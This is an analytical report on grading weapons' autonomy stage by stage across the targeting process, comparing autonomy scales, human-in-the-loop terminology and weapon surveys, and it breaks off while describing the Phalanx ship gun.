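# Stage-by-stage autonomy profiles for weapons across the targeting process

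## The four-stage model and how a weapon reaches its target

Most governments and campaign groups use "autonomous weapon" to mean a weapon that can select and attack targets without further human action once someone has switched it on. In *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Lundgren and Wood (2026) find this usage at the US Department of Defense, the International Committee of the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch, among many others. They also point out that the definition is broad enough to include missile interceptors that have existed for decades, as well as landmines.

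A definition of this kind sorts weapons into two groups, but in any attack a person or machine has to look for the target, recognise it, choose it and hit it. Militaries have automated some of these tasks more than others. Some missiles steer themselves to an aircraft that a pilot chose. Some software searches imagery for objects that an officer may later decide to bomb, but never controls a weapon.

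An autonomy profile records that unevenness by grading a weapon on each of four kinds of work. These kinds come from human factors, the study of how people work with machines.

### The 2000 model

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, wanted to give designers an objective basis for deciding which functions of a system to automate, and how far. They started from the observation that automation reduces people's work but also changes the work that remains, and can add new work because people have to coordinate with the machine.

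They sorted functions into four classes, which later writers usually call stages: information acquisition, information analysis, decision and action selection (decision selection for short), and action implementation. Automation in each stage can range from fully manual to fully automatic, and a single system can have a different level in each.

The stages follow a simplified account of how a person processes information. For example, a driver's eyes take in the road. The driver recognises a child near the kerb and keeps that in mind along with the car's speed, then decides to brake and presses the pedal. Real thinking is messier, and the steps overlap, but each step has a rough machine counterpart.

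The meaning of "low" and "high" automation depends on the stage. In information acquisition, a machine at the low end might only move a sensor along a path that a person set. At a higher level, it organises the incoming data and highlights parts of it. At the high end, it filters the data and shows the operator only what passes the filter. A filtered display may look like a highlighted one, but it leaves out some of what the sensor collected. In information analysis, a low level of automation might project an aircraft's path a minute ahead, while a high level merges several inputs into one conclusion, such as "hostile".

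In decision selection, a machine at a low level of automation lists options. At successively higher levels, it narrows them to one, carries that one out if a person agrees, carries it out unless a person objects, and finally acts without consulting anyone. Sheridan and William Verplank had laid out a similar ten-step progression in 1978. In action implementation, the level is how much of the physical execution the machine does.

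Software that "helps people decide" could automate either analysis or decision. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo (2007), in *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems*, distinguish the two by whether the software attaches values to the possible courses of action, which decision automation does and information automation typically does not. In a simulated battlefield task they describe, people had to match friendly units to enemy ones. A list of possible pairings, with distances and similar facts, counted as information automation. A list sorted by priority counted as the lowest form of decision automation. By this test, a ranked list of targets is low-level automation of the third stage, decision, even if a person makes every choice from it.

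Parasuraman and colleagues also proposed an order in which to judge a design. The primary criteria are the consequences for human performance. A designer picks a tentative level of automation for each stage and asks how it would affect the operator's mental workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and skills that fade without practice. The secondary criteria include the reliability of the automation and the consequences of a wrong decision or action. The case for using this order for weapons, even though an error may kill someone, is that the operator is often there to catch the machine's errors, and a design that leaves the operator overloaded or inattentive has removed that protection before anyone calculates reliability.

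Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo applied the model to military command. They said designers could automate the first two stages to a very high level, but recommended keeping decision automation moderate unless it could be perfectly reliable, which they thought was rarely possible. Where lethality or safety was at stake, they said the operator should take part in the steps leading up to the decision as well as make the final decision. They based these recommendations partly on experiments in which wrong recommendations harmed people's choices more than imperfect status information did.

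They also expected that overriding lethal systems would always be a human responsibility. This was both a recommendation and a forecast, and the forecast may already be wrong. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes the V2U, a Russian loitering munition (a drone that searches an area and then crashes into its target) deployed in February 2025. It can reportedly perceive, select and engage targets without operator control, though it was Ukrainian intelligence that described it as autonomous.

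### Find, fix, track, target, engage, assess

US forces plan attacks through their own six-phase cycle, which begins with a commander's objectives and ends with an assessment of the results. The fifth phase, in which units carry out their missions, contains a shorter sequence, often called the kill chain: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess (F2T2EA). The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) sets out inputs and outputs for each step. Forces use the sequence mostly for "dynamic" targeting, which deals with targets that turn up during current operations. For targets planned in advance, they use the same steps to confirm or cancel earlier decisions. From here on, "stage" always means a part of the 2000 model and "step" a part of F2T2EA.

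In the find step, sensors detect something that might be a target, and the force makes a first judgement of what it is. In the fix step, the force turns sensors onto that object to confirm its identity and exact location, and to estimate how long it will remain vulnerable. The main result is what the military calls positive identification. In the track step, the force keeps the object under observation until the effect of the attack is clear. If the sensors lose the object, the force goes back to the fix step and possibly to the find step.

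Most of the deliberation happens in the target step. Staff check the object against the commander's guidance, the law of war, the rules of engagement and the no-strike list. They also estimate collateral damage, choose a weapon and obtain approval. The engage step covers the order and the strike. The assess step is a first look at the damage, and a confirmed miss may lead to a second attack.

The steps correspond roughly to the stages: find, fix and track to information, target to decision, and engage to action. The Joint Chiefs of Staff come close to this mapping when they describe find, fix, track and assess as heavy on intelligence and surveillance, and target and engage as heavy on decision-making. The work inside each step fits the stages less neatly than this mapping suggests.

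| Step | Information acquisition | Information analysis | Decision selection | Action implementation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find | Sensors search an area | Judge whether a detection could be a target | Nominate it, pass it on or discard it | |
| Fix | Sensors focus on the object | Confirm identity, location and time available | | |
| Track | Sensors follow the object | Update its position and movement | Set priorities among sensors | Guide the weapon, once launched |
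| Target | | Check restrictions, estimate collateral damage | Choose a weapon, approve the attack | |
| Engage | Watch for changes | Keep checking the identification | Continue or call off | Transmit the order, strike |
| Assess | Observe the result | Estimate the damage | Recommend a second attack or none | |

The find step shows the problem best. When the force detects an "emerging target", the doctrine's term for a detection worth evaluating, it can confirm it as a target it had already planned to attack, nominate it for dynamic targeting, pass it to the slower, deliberate process, keep looking at it, or discard it and perhaps add it to the no-strike list. Pointing a camera at a road is information acquisition. Concluding that the thing on the road is an enemy vehicle is analysis, and putting that vehicle forward for attack while dropping the one behind it is at least the beginning of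 decision selection. So a product that a manufacturer says automates "finding" might hold a camera steady, draw a box around a vehicle it has classed as hostile, or place that vehicle in a queue for attack.

Earlier attempts to combine the two kinds of scheme had the same overlap. Phister mapped the variables of a NATO model of command into each event of a seven-event kill chain, a version with "anticipate" added at the front. The variables were grouped under five headings: environment, information, awareness, understanding and decision.

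*New Paths from Sensor to Shooter* (Hew, 2017), an Australian defence study, bases its model of four activities (measure, track, decide, act) directly on the 2000 model by Parasuraman and colleagues. The last two activities match the last two stages of the 2000 model. Hew writes that the first two do not match exactly because Parasuraman and colleagues described acquisition and analysis only through loose analogies. Hew instead defines each activity by what it produces. A measurement is a reading at a place and time, such as the colour of one pixel, and a track is a statement that an object has some property over an interval of time. This separates the first two stages fairly sharply. Software that outputs "vehicle, moving north" is doing analysis, even if its maker sells it as part of the camera.

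The order of events is also a poor guide to which stage a piece of work belongs to, so the stage has to be decided by the kind of work. The Joint Chiefs of Staff allow the steps to run in parallel and to repeat. They note that an aircraft carrying both sensors and weapons may complete every step from find to assess on its own, with find and fix nearly simultaneous and approval much shortened. Hew makes a similar point about artillery, where an observer keeps watching while the guns fire.

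Identification varies most in where it falls in the targeting sequence. In a note to NATO's targeting doctrine (2016), Italy insisted that forces acquire positive identification during the mission only in dynamic targeting, and that they do so in the fix step of a variant sequence that adds "exploit" before "assess". US doctrine also puts it in the fix step. But the find step already requires a judgement about what the object might be, and a separate identification check continues through the engagement. In the four-stage model, all of this is information analysis, whenever it happens.

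### Grades from 0 to 3

The 2000 model by Parasuraman and colleagues treats automation as a continuum. A coarser scale is more practical for comparing weapons, so this report uses the grades 0 to 3 as a shorthand, which is not part of the original model. The grades depend on what a person can still do about the machine's work.

| Stage | 0: a person does the work | 1: the machine offers, a person must approve | 2: the machine proceeds, a person can check or stop it | 3: the machine proceeds, no one can intervene |
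|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information acquisition | The operator aims the sensor and watches the raw feed | The machine proposes where to look and the operator confirms | The machine steers and filters, but the operator can open the raw feed or redirect the sensor | The machine steers and filters, and the operator sees only what passes the filter, or nothing |
| Information analysis | The operator works out what the object is | The machine suggests a label, which counts only if the operator accepts it | The machine labels objects itself, but the operator can look at the data behind a label and correct it | The machine's label stands, and no one can look behind it |
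| Decision selection | The operator chooses the target | The machine nominates a target and waits for approval | The machine chooses a target and goes ahead unless the operator vetoes it | The machine chooses a target and no one can veto it |
| Action implementation | The operator steers and fires | The machine prepares each manoeuvre or shot and the operator releases it | The machine carries out the attack, but the operator can abort or take over | The machine carries out the attack and no one can abort |

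A profile lists the four grades in brackets, in stage order. A rifle in a soldier's hands has the profile (0,0,0,0). A weapon that searches, recognises, chooses and strikes with no way to call it back has the profile (3,3,3,3).

In the first two stages, the difference between grades 2 and 3 is often whether the analyst can still see the raw data. Suppose software watches forty video feeds and shows an analyst only the clips that contain vehicles. If the analyst can open any feed and look at what the software left out, acquisition is at grade 2. If the system discards the rest, acquisition is at grade 3, although the analyst's screen might look the same. The analyst then can't find a vehicle the software missed, or a school bus parked beside it. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo considered the visibility of raw data one of the advantages of information automation over decision automation, but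 that advantage depends on whether the filter is designed to keep the data available.

The grades only give an order, and the distance from 0 to 1 need not equal the distance from 2 to 3. Adding up a profile therefore produces a meaningless number. For example, (3,0,0,0) and (0,0,3,0) both sum to three but describe very different weapons. The grades also record only whether a person can intervene, not whether they would have the time and knowledge to do it well, so giving an operator four seconds to veto an attack still counts as grade 2.

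People grading the same system are most likely to disagree about approval, because it sits on the border between the third stage, decision selection, and the fourth, action implementation. The Theater High Altitude Area Defense system, or THAAD, is a fielded US system for shooting down ballistic missiles. In a 2007 paper, Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo rate its automation as relatively high in acquisition, analysis and decision selection, but low in action implementation because a person controls the execution. One could equally say that the person who controls the firing makes the decision. For consistency, approving or refusing an attack on a particular object belongs to decision selection, and controlling the weapon's movement or firing belongs to action implementation. A veto before launch therefore affects the third grade, and an abort after launch affects the fourth. Under that rule,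 if the THAAD crew approves or refuses each interception, the system's decision stage is at grade 1, lower than the 2007 paper's description suggests.

### A drone that locks on

A small attack drone is a good example because the work divides cleanly between operator and machine. The operator flies the drone over a road, steering its camera and watching live video. No software selects or filters the picture, so information acquisition is at 0. When a truck comes into view, the operator recognises it as a military supply vehicle from its shape and markings, so information analysis is also at 0. Two other trucks are nearby, but the operator chooses the first and draws a box around it on the screen, which puts decision selection at 0.

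From then on, software follows the patch of image inside the box from frame to frame, corrects the drone's course as the truck moves, and flies the drone into it. If jamming or a hill has cut the radio link by this point, the operator cannot call the drone back, so action implementation is at 3 and the whole profile is (0,0,0,3). If the link holds and the operator has an abort button, the profile is (0,0,0,2).

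Just Security describes earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition, as having terminal guidance that could pursue a selected target after the weapon lost its data connection. Operators piloted it for most of the flight and gave up control only at the final dive. Strictly, such a weapon has two profiles in one sortie, (0,0,0,0) while the operator is flying it and (0,0,0,3) during the dive.

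The drone also shows why "track" belongs to more than one stage. Before the operator chooses a truck, tracking it on screen helps them understand the scene, so tracking belongs to the information stages. After the choice, the same kind of image processing helps steer the drone, so it is part of carrying out the attack.

The drone's profile of (0,0,0,3) is correct if the unit under study is the whole attack and the decision in question is which object to strike. A fair objection to the three zeros is that, at a fine enough scale, any homing weapon runs through all four stages many times a second. Hew analyses a close relative of the drone, a laser-guided munition that an aircraft launches and that then homes in on a spot of laser light. Hew's chart assigns the munition its own measuring, tracking and deciding, since it determines where it will fly after launch. A drawback of scoring the whole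 attack is that the profile will still show a 0 for decision selection if the tracking software slips from the first truck to the one next to it, even though the machine has in effect changed the target.

### In the loop and on the loop

Most public debate about autonomous weapons classifies them by where a person stands relative to a "loop" of decisions. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each engagement. With a human on the loop, the engagement goes ahead unless a person stops it. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) quotes a definition of on-the-loop weapons as robots that select targets and deliver force under the oversight of an operator who can override them. In the notation above, "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop" are grades 1, 2 and 3 at the decision stage.

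The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches the three phrases to the categories in Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. Semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected, have a human in the loop. Operator-supervised weapons have a human on the loop, and fully autonomous weapons have a human out of the loop. The semi-autonomous category explicitly includes "fire and forget" missiles, which guide themselves to a target that a person identified. The locked-on drone would also be semi-autonomous, despite its grade of 3 for action, because the category depends on who selected the target. The category also doesn't distinguish between an operator who picked the truck unaided (grade 0) and one who pressed "approve" when software suggested it (grade 1).

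A weapon's grade depends on both what it can do and how a force uses it. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drones as having an operator on the loop, which would be grade 2 for decision selection. But according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, cited by Just Security, the operator must make the final decision once the drone has identified a potential target. Used that way, the drone is at grade 1, though a change of settings or orders could return it to grade 2.

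US policy may be moving in this direction more broadly, though the public evidence is second-hand. *媒体：五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用* (2026), a summary of Western press reports by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, describes a revision of the Pentagon's targeting doctrine. Under the current rules, people initiate actions. The revised text raises the possibility of moving to systems in which AI initiates them under human control. That wording suggests a shift from grades 0 and 1 towards grade 2, but "under human control" could also mean that a person must approve the action, which would leave the decision at grade 1.

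The loop vocabulary is harder to apply to groups of targets. The directive lets a semi-autonomous weapon engage a "specific target group" that an operator selected, such as a particular formation of tanks. Just Security describes a case in which a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a formation that aircraft spotted twenty minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter before the swarm arrives. If the drones then hunt for individual tanks across the area, they choose each vehicle they hit and judge whether it belonged to the formation a person selected. The directive does not specify how tightly bounded a group must be, so the swarm might still count as semi-autonomous, with a human in the loop. A profile avoids that result only if its third grade refers to the choice of the individual object struck. That grade is 3 in this case because the drones choose each tank and no one can veto each choice.

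## The argument for four grades instead of one

The drone that locked onto a truck has the profile (0,0,0,3) after it loses its radio link. Suppose another force attacks a similar truck with a crewed aircraft after targeting software recommends the attack. The software scans dozens of video feeds, keeps the clips it scores as interesting and deletes the rest, so information acquisition is at 3. It labels one vehicle "enemy supply truck", and nobody can open the data behind the label, so information analysis is also at 3. It nominates the truck and an officer approves the attack, which puts decision selection at 1. An aircrew flies to the coordinates at night and releases a bomb by hand, so action implementation is at 0 and the whole profile is (3,3,1,0).

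These attacks go wrong in different ways. The drone's operator saw and recognised the truck, but can't call the drone back if a family walks up to the truck. The officer and the aircrew can call off their attack until the bomb falls, but they can't tell that the label was wrong from the start. The drone needs a link that survives jamming, while the software needs to keep its footage and let the officer look at it.

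### Reducing a profile to one number

Anyone who wants a single grade for each attack has to derive it from the four. There are several ways to do that:

| Rule | Drone (0,0,0,3) | Software and crewed strike (3,3,1,0) |
|---|---|---|
| Take the highest grade | 3 | 3 |
| Take the average | 0.75 | 1.75 |
| Take the decision grade only | 0 | 1 |

Taking the highest grade gives both attacks a 3, even though the 3s are at opposite ends of the process. The decision grade differs slightly between them, but both attacks still have a human in the loop, and that grade doesn't reflect the deleted footage or the missing abort button.

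Like a sum, the average treats ranks as quantities, so it doesn't justify saying that the second attack is more than twice as automated as the first. Averaging can also put systems in the wrong order, or at least an arbitrary one. For example, (2,2,0,0) averages 1 and (3,0,0,0) averages 0.75. If someone renumbered the grades 0, 1, 2 and 10, which keeps their order, the first average would still be 1 but the second would rise to 2.5.

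If every stage counts equally, renumbering the grades can't put the drone ahead of the software, because the software's grades from high to low are 3, 3, 1 and 0, and the drone's are 3, 0, 0 and 0. But someone who thinks the last chance to stop an attack matters most might give action implementation 70% of the weight and each other stage 10%. The drone would then score 2.1 and the software 0.7.

Without either assumption, we can still rank one profile above another if it is at least as high in every stage and higher in at least one. By this test, the drone without a radio link, (0,0,0,3), ranks above the same drone with a working abort button, (0,0,0,2). The drone and the software can't be ranked against each other, because the drone is higher in action implementation and the software is higher in the other three stages. Mathematicians call this a partial ordering because it can leave some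 pairs unranked.

One profile ranks above another only if it has a higher grade in at least one stage and a lower grade in none. Four grades in four stages allow 256 profiles, which make 32,640 pairs, and this test ranks only 9,744 of them, or about 30%. Real weapons are not spread evenly over the 256 profiles, so the share among them could be quite different. Still, profiles are unlikely to produce a complete ranking of weapons. They are better suited to following one weapon through its upgrades. If a new version raises one grade and lowers none, the weapon has become more automated however the grades are numbered, and no choice of weights for the stages can make it less automated.

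### From autonomous systems to autonomous functions

Defence researchers were already recommending in the mid-2010s that autonomy be attributed to individual functions rather than whole systems. In *Autonomy in Defence Systems*, Kuptel and Williams (2014) presented policy guidance from the Multinational Capability Development Campaign (MCDC), a programme involving 19 nations, NATO and the European Union. They argued that only sentient creatures are truly autonomous, and that machines can only perform certain functions, such as navigation or fuel management, without human intervention.

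Kuptel and Williams' practical worry was that the phrase "autonomous system" is ambiguous. People who use it usually assume that only some of the system's functions run by themselves, but they don't say which, and a system may have millions. Kuptel and Williams would have liked to drop the phrase but thought it was too common. They advised policymakers to concentrate on the level of human control and accountability, and on the type of decision the machine takes over.

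Andrew Williams then reviewed the existing scales in a chapter of Williams and Scharre's *Autonomous Systems* (2015), a book from NATO's transformation command. Many are single-level scales, like Sheridan and Verplank's ten steps. The US Office of Naval Research has a six-level scale, from "human operated" to "fully autonomous". Clough, at the US Air Force Research Laboratory, has one for drones that runs from 0 to 10, and a NATO industry group has one with four levels.

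These scales do not all measure the same thing. Sheridan's levels rise as the person loses control over the decision. Clough's rise as the aircraft handles more by itself, so a drone that coordinates with other drones in flight could reach level 5 even if a person approves every shot. The NATO group reserved its top level for systems that learn and modify their own rules. The same drone could therefore rank high on one scale and low on another. Williams also criticises linear scales as ambiguous and for not referring to specific functions.

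Multidimensional scales give a system several levels. Examples are the 2000 model by Parasuraman and colleagues and a NASA scale by Proud, Hart and Mrozinski (2003). The NASA scale has eight levels for each part of the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), US Air Force colonel John Boyd's description of decision-making. Williams objects that it is unclear what to do when a system has different levels in different dimensions. An autonomy profile avoids that difficulty by keeping the levels separate. Williams also objects that a level depends on how the analyst divides up the functions, and this objection applies fully to profiles.

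Contextual scales also consider conditions outside the machine. The best-known example in Williams's review comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. It divides a mission into subtasks, scores each for mission complexity, environmental difficulty and the human interface, and combines the scores into a weighted average for the whole mission. This includes conditions that a profile leaves out, but it reintroduces the problems of averaging.

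The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, had already rejected levels of autonomy altogether in 2012. As Williams recounts, its task force thought that studies of levels focused too much on the computer and too little on how people and computers work together, and noted that a system could be at more than one level at the same time. The board wanted designers to state which mental tasks go to the person and which to the machine, and to let this division vary with the phase of the mission and the level of command. A profile can vary by phase if the analyst writes a new one for each. But it doesn't record the level of command, so a target that needs approval gets a 1 for decision selection whether a lieutenant or a general approves it.

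Williams recommended the phrase "system with autonomous functions". In the same year, Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz similarly recommended thinking about "autonomous functions" instead of calling an entire vehicle or system autonomous. Lundgren and Wood quote this recommendation in their 2026 paper on definitions.

Lundgren and Wood turn this advice into a template. They start with a basic definition of an autonomous weapon system and add modules to it, including one for the level of autonomy ("level n") and one for the functions that have it ("functions x, y, z"). The drone fits the template easily, with level 3 in action implementation. The software fits less well because the template has a single n for all functions, and the software has level 3 in two functions and level 1 in another. Giving each function its own n fixes this. If the functions are the four stages, the result is an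 autonomy profile.

Lundgren and Wood don't prescribe the four stages. They suggest F2T2EA or the OODA loop as ways to list functions, and they think the right definition depends on what it's for. They also offer modules for features that a profile doesn't cover, such as whether the weapon targets people or objects, can move, or operates in a swarm.

### Finding a target and following one

Lundgren and Wood compare two ways of dividing the work to show why the function matters. They consider a machine that tracks a target a person has already identified "much less fraught" than one that finds a target and hands the tracking to a person. They offer no evidence for this, but the reasoning is plausible. If a machine picks out the wrong truck, everything a person does afterwards may help attack it. If a person has identified the truck from their own knowledge of the situation, the machine has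 a narrower job and someone is clearly answerable for the identification.

The comparison becomes less clear once we fill in the rest of each profile. Suppose the machine finds a truck, and an officer then follows it with a camera for ten minutes before deciding whether to attack. If the officer can see the raw picture, they have ten minutes to notice that the truck is delivering bread. Now suppose the officer identifies the truck, and a drone without a radio link follows it under a bridge. If the tracking software comes out following a different truck, nobody can correct it. Here I expect most people would worry more about the machine that follows the truck than the machine that finds it.

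The advice from human-factors research is also hard to reconcile with the claim. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo accepted very high automation of the two information stages as long as a person made the final lethal decision, which is roughly the arrangement that Lundgren and Wood consider more fraught. A little experimental evidence supports that advice. In *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), a computer located and identified targets for pilots, and those who kept control of weapon release responded faster on a separate monitoring task than those whose computer also fired. But the experiment didn't test having pilots identify a target and leave a machine to follow it, so it doesn't show which arrangement is safer.

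Lundgren and Wood's claim is most convincing when nobody can check the machine's identification and someone can still stop the machine's tracking, as in a comparison of something like (3,3,1,0) with (0,0,0,2). The claim looks doubtful for a comparison of (2,2,0,0) with (0,0,0,3). Knowing which function is automated is therefore not enough to judge how risky the arrangement is, and the grades of the other stages can reverse the answer.

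### Overlapping stages and uneven ladders

One objection to profiles is that the stages overlap and feed back into each other. Targeting software may use its earlier results to aim the camera. If it wrongly classifies a road as empty, it moves the camera elsewhere, so an error in analysis causes a gap in acquisition. Grades of 3 in both stages show that no one can intervene in either, but not that one fault caused the other. An investigator would need a diagram of the system to establish that.

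Grading is still possible despite feedback, because one can ask what a person can do about each kind of output. Drawing the boundaries between activities is harder. The NASA scale puts a person's limited time to veto in its "act" column, whereas an autonomy profile counts a veto before launch as part of decision selection. Two analysts could therefore agree on every fact about a weapon and still write different profiles. Defining each activity by what it produces, as Hew does, reduces this problem only if everyone who compares profiles uses the same definitions.

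Another objection is that a single scale doesn't fit all four stages. The ten-level table in the 2000 paper, which MITRE's *Automation in Aviation* cites, is titled "Levels of Automation of Decision and Action Selection". Its levels concern suggesting, approving and vetoing, and it is hard to say what a veto would mean for a sensor collecting images. Proud and colleagues therefore wrote a separate scale for each stage. At the fourth level for "observe", for example, the computer displays all the information and highlights what is relevant, while at the fourth level for "act" it gives the person a set time to veto.

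The grades from 0 to 3 are a compromise, with one criterion for all four stages but a separate description for each. A 3 in acquisition is therefore not equivalent to a 3 in action. Averaging the grades or taking the highest treats them as if they were equivalent. The partial ordering avoids this problem because it only compares grades within the same stage, such as acquisition with acquisition.

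Four grades per stage also leave out a lot of detail. A filter that deletes 1% of the footage and a filter that deletes 99% both get a 3. More grades would separate them but would lead to more arguments about borderline cases.

### The dispute over levels of automation

In 2017 and 2018, the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* ran a debate about whether levels of automation are useful. David Kaber of North Carolina State University wrote the lead article. According to EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*, Kaber acknowledged several criticisms, including that levels don't identify who is responsible for outcomes and don't address the right design question. He still wanted to keep levels and make them more detailed, partly because designers had nothing better.

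In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning replied that more detail was unlikely to help. Their main concern was whether designers could predict how a given level of automation would affect performance, workload and awareness of the situation. A 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments had found fairly clear patterns, but Jamieson and Skraaning pointed out that only four of the 18 used participants who weren't students. They added their own experiment with licensed nuclear plant operators to those four.

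The patterns found in student experiments largely disappeared in five experiments with trained professionals doing complicated work. Routine performance on the main task correlated positively with the degree of automation in one experiment, negatively in another and not at all in the other three. Five experiments on widely varying tasks are too few to prove that the level of automation has no effect on professionals. But weapon crews are also trained professionals doing complicated work, so predictions from student experiments may not carry over to them.

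Jamieson and Skraaning also described practitioners who had tried and abandoned single-level scales. Several airlines had defined levels of automation for their pilots as a simple hierarchy, but rewrote their policies after finding that pilots switched on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features independently, in combinations that had no natural order. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone in the room found levels of automation useful, and nobody did.

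The airline case supports grading functions separately, but Jamieson and Skraaning did not draw that conclusion. They warned that separate scales for each stage or function could end up describing one unique case after another, without general predictions to help designers.

This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to judge a weapon's danger from its profile. It matters less if the profile only describes where people can intervene, because that description can be accurate even if it doesn't predict how well they will do so. Analysts also don't have to treat every weapon as a unique case. Many missiles and drones that home in on a target a person chose will share the profile (0,0,0,3), and an analyst can ask whether they fail in similar ways.

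Wickens, who co-wrote the 2000 paper, defended the approach in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* (2017), arguing that both simpler and more elaborate versions of a model based on "degree of automation" could answer some of Kaber's concerns. The degree of automation rises when automation reaches a higher level within a stage or extends to a later stage. This helps rank designs that differ in one of those respects, but it doesn't settle the comparison between the drone and the software, because the drone's automation comes in the latest stage and the software's covers more of the earlier ones.

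### Surroundings, time and dependence

Matthew Johnson and Jeffrey Bradshaw, who also took part in the debate, wanted designers to start from how people and machines depend on each other, and then decide what to automate. A profile seems to do the opposite, since it divides the work into four parts and shows who controls each.

In the software example, the officer's approval counts as a 1 for decision selection. It would also count as a 1 if the officer had watched the truck all morning and the software had merely suggested attacking it. The decision grade alone doesn't show that, in the first case, the officer depends on the machine for everything they know about the truck. Reading the grades together partly addresses this. The profiles (3,3,1,0) and (0,0,1,0) have the same decision grade, but the 3s indicate that the approval rests on information nobody could check. The phrase "human in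 the loop" doesn't convey this. But a profile can't show whether the officer had a second source, such as a patrol near the road.

Profiles also leave out the weapon's surroundings. A weapon that attacks anything shaped like a warship has the same profile in the open ocean and outside a busy port, though it is much more likely to hit a civilian ship near the port. Kuptel and Williams listed the operating environment, the risk from a wrong decision, and the command relationship between person and machine among the factors policymakers should weigh. Williams went further and argued that autonomy, unlike mass or colour, has a definite meaning only in relation to particular conditions.

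The grades also leave out time, so a four-second veto still counts as grade 2. One could add grades for time and environment, but each new grade would make it harder to rank any two systems. It is probably better to note beside the profile how long the person has, what else they can consult and where the force will use the weapon.

### What a single grade does better

A rule has to give a yes or no answer, which is easy with a single grade. Profiles can also give one if the rule sets a ceiling for each stage. With a ceiling of (3,2,1,3), for example, the drone would pass and the software would fail, because nobody can check what its labels are based on. This works even though neither ranks above the other. But governments would have to agree on four limits instead of one, and on how to divide the stages.

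A single grade is also easier to explain and remember. Williams says linear scales give policymakers a reasonable understanding of autonomy and are simple to write into laws and regulations. One example is the levels of driving automation from SAE, an engineering body. Jamieson and Skraaning note that these levels leave out automatic emergency braking and lane-keeping assistance, which plainly control a car at times. The levels still gave carmakers and regulators a common scale.

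Some purposes require little more than one grade. A government that wants to forbid machines from choosing human targets without a person's approval needs little beyond the decision grade. A ministry could screen weapons by their highest grade, ordering a closer review of any weapon with a 3 in any stage, without claiming that all 3s are equally dangerous. Lundgren and Wood criticize broad definitions but accept that a broad definition can support the most basic norms. Government experts in Geneva have spent more than ten years on definitions of autonomous weapons without reaching universal agreement, and a treaty that depended on four grades would give them more to disagree about.

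## Profiles of weapons and targeting software in use

Grades for real weapons have to rely on what manufacturers, armed forces, researchers and journalists have published. These accounts usually describe what a weapon can do without an operator, but give much less detail about what the operator can see or can still stop. Some of the grades below could therefore be either of two numbers.

Many weapons have several operating modes, so each profile covers one attack in one mode. As before, the decision grade refers to the choice of the individual object to strike.

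### Surveys of autonomous functions

In 2016, diplomats discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva kept returning to the same two or three examples. The Red Cross wanted more data, and Heather Roff, a researcher at Arizona State University, compiled a database of 284 weapon systems. Conn (2016), in *The Problem of Defining Autonomous Weapons*, describes how Roff recorded whether each system had each of about 20 capabilities, such as navigation, homing, target identification and firing. Roff grouped the capabilities into three indices: self-mobility, self-direction (mostly target identification) and self-determination (setting goals, planning and communicating). Most "smart" weapons scored high on the first two, and few if any had self-determination.

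A larger survey followed a year later from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017), in *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, covered 381 systems that 12 major arms-producing countries had deployed or were developing. Of these, 175 were armed, 195 were unarmed and 11 were unclear. The researchers looked for at least three independent sources on each system and used a colour code to show how reliable the information was. They sorted autonomous functions into five areas, and one system could appear in several:

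| Function | Systems | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Mobility | 277 | Navigating, homing, taking off and landing |
| Targeting | 154 | Identifying, tracking, prioritising and selecting targets, sometimes attacking them |
| Intelligence | 56 | Detecting explosives, intruders or gunfire |
| Interoperability | 55 | Sharing data, moving in formation |
| Health management | 42 | Refuelling, detecting faults |

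Autonomy was most often used for movement. In 50 of the 154 systems with autonomous targeting functions, those functions only assisted an operator, who decided whether to attack. Another 49 systems could attack without an operator's direct involvement, and most of those protected ships, bases or vehicles against incoming projectiles. Another 24 were unarmed or of unknown status. Boulanin and Verbruggen could not establish whether the remaining 31, mostly air defence systems, could attack by themselves.

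These figures can't be converted into autonomy profiles because SIPRI's targeting category covers all four stages and its mobility category includes homing, which a profile treats as part of carrying out an attack. The figures do indicate possible grades for decision selection, since the group of 50 is at grade 1 at most and the group of 49 can reach grade 2 or 3. But the grade that most public debate is about remained unknown for a fifth of the systems with targeting functions.

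The survey also left out most guided munitions, such as cruise missiles and torpedoes, because cataloguing them would have required a separate study. The dataset therefore has few weapons with the profile (0,0,0,3), which may be one of the most common.

Later work has been narrower. *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue (v.1)* (Watts and Bode, 2023) describes 24 loitering munitions in detail. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) cites a 2024 paper by Simmons-Edler and colleagues that lists many air, ground and naval systems and calls for agreed levels of "functional autonomy". *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), written for SIPRI, compares autonomous weapons with targeting software across the phases of the targeting cycle. This is closer to a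 stage-by-stage analysis, but it does not provide a new count. The 2017 figures still seem to be the broadest available, but they predate most of the drones now flying in Ukraine.

### A ship's gun and a tank's shield

Phalanx is an American rapid-fire gun with its own radar. Navies mount it on ships as a last defence against missiles. The radar searches for objects, and the control system checks whether each one is getting closer, whether its predicted path will hit the ship, and how fast it is moving. Phalanx can fire if the object is on course for the ship and its speed falls within set limits.

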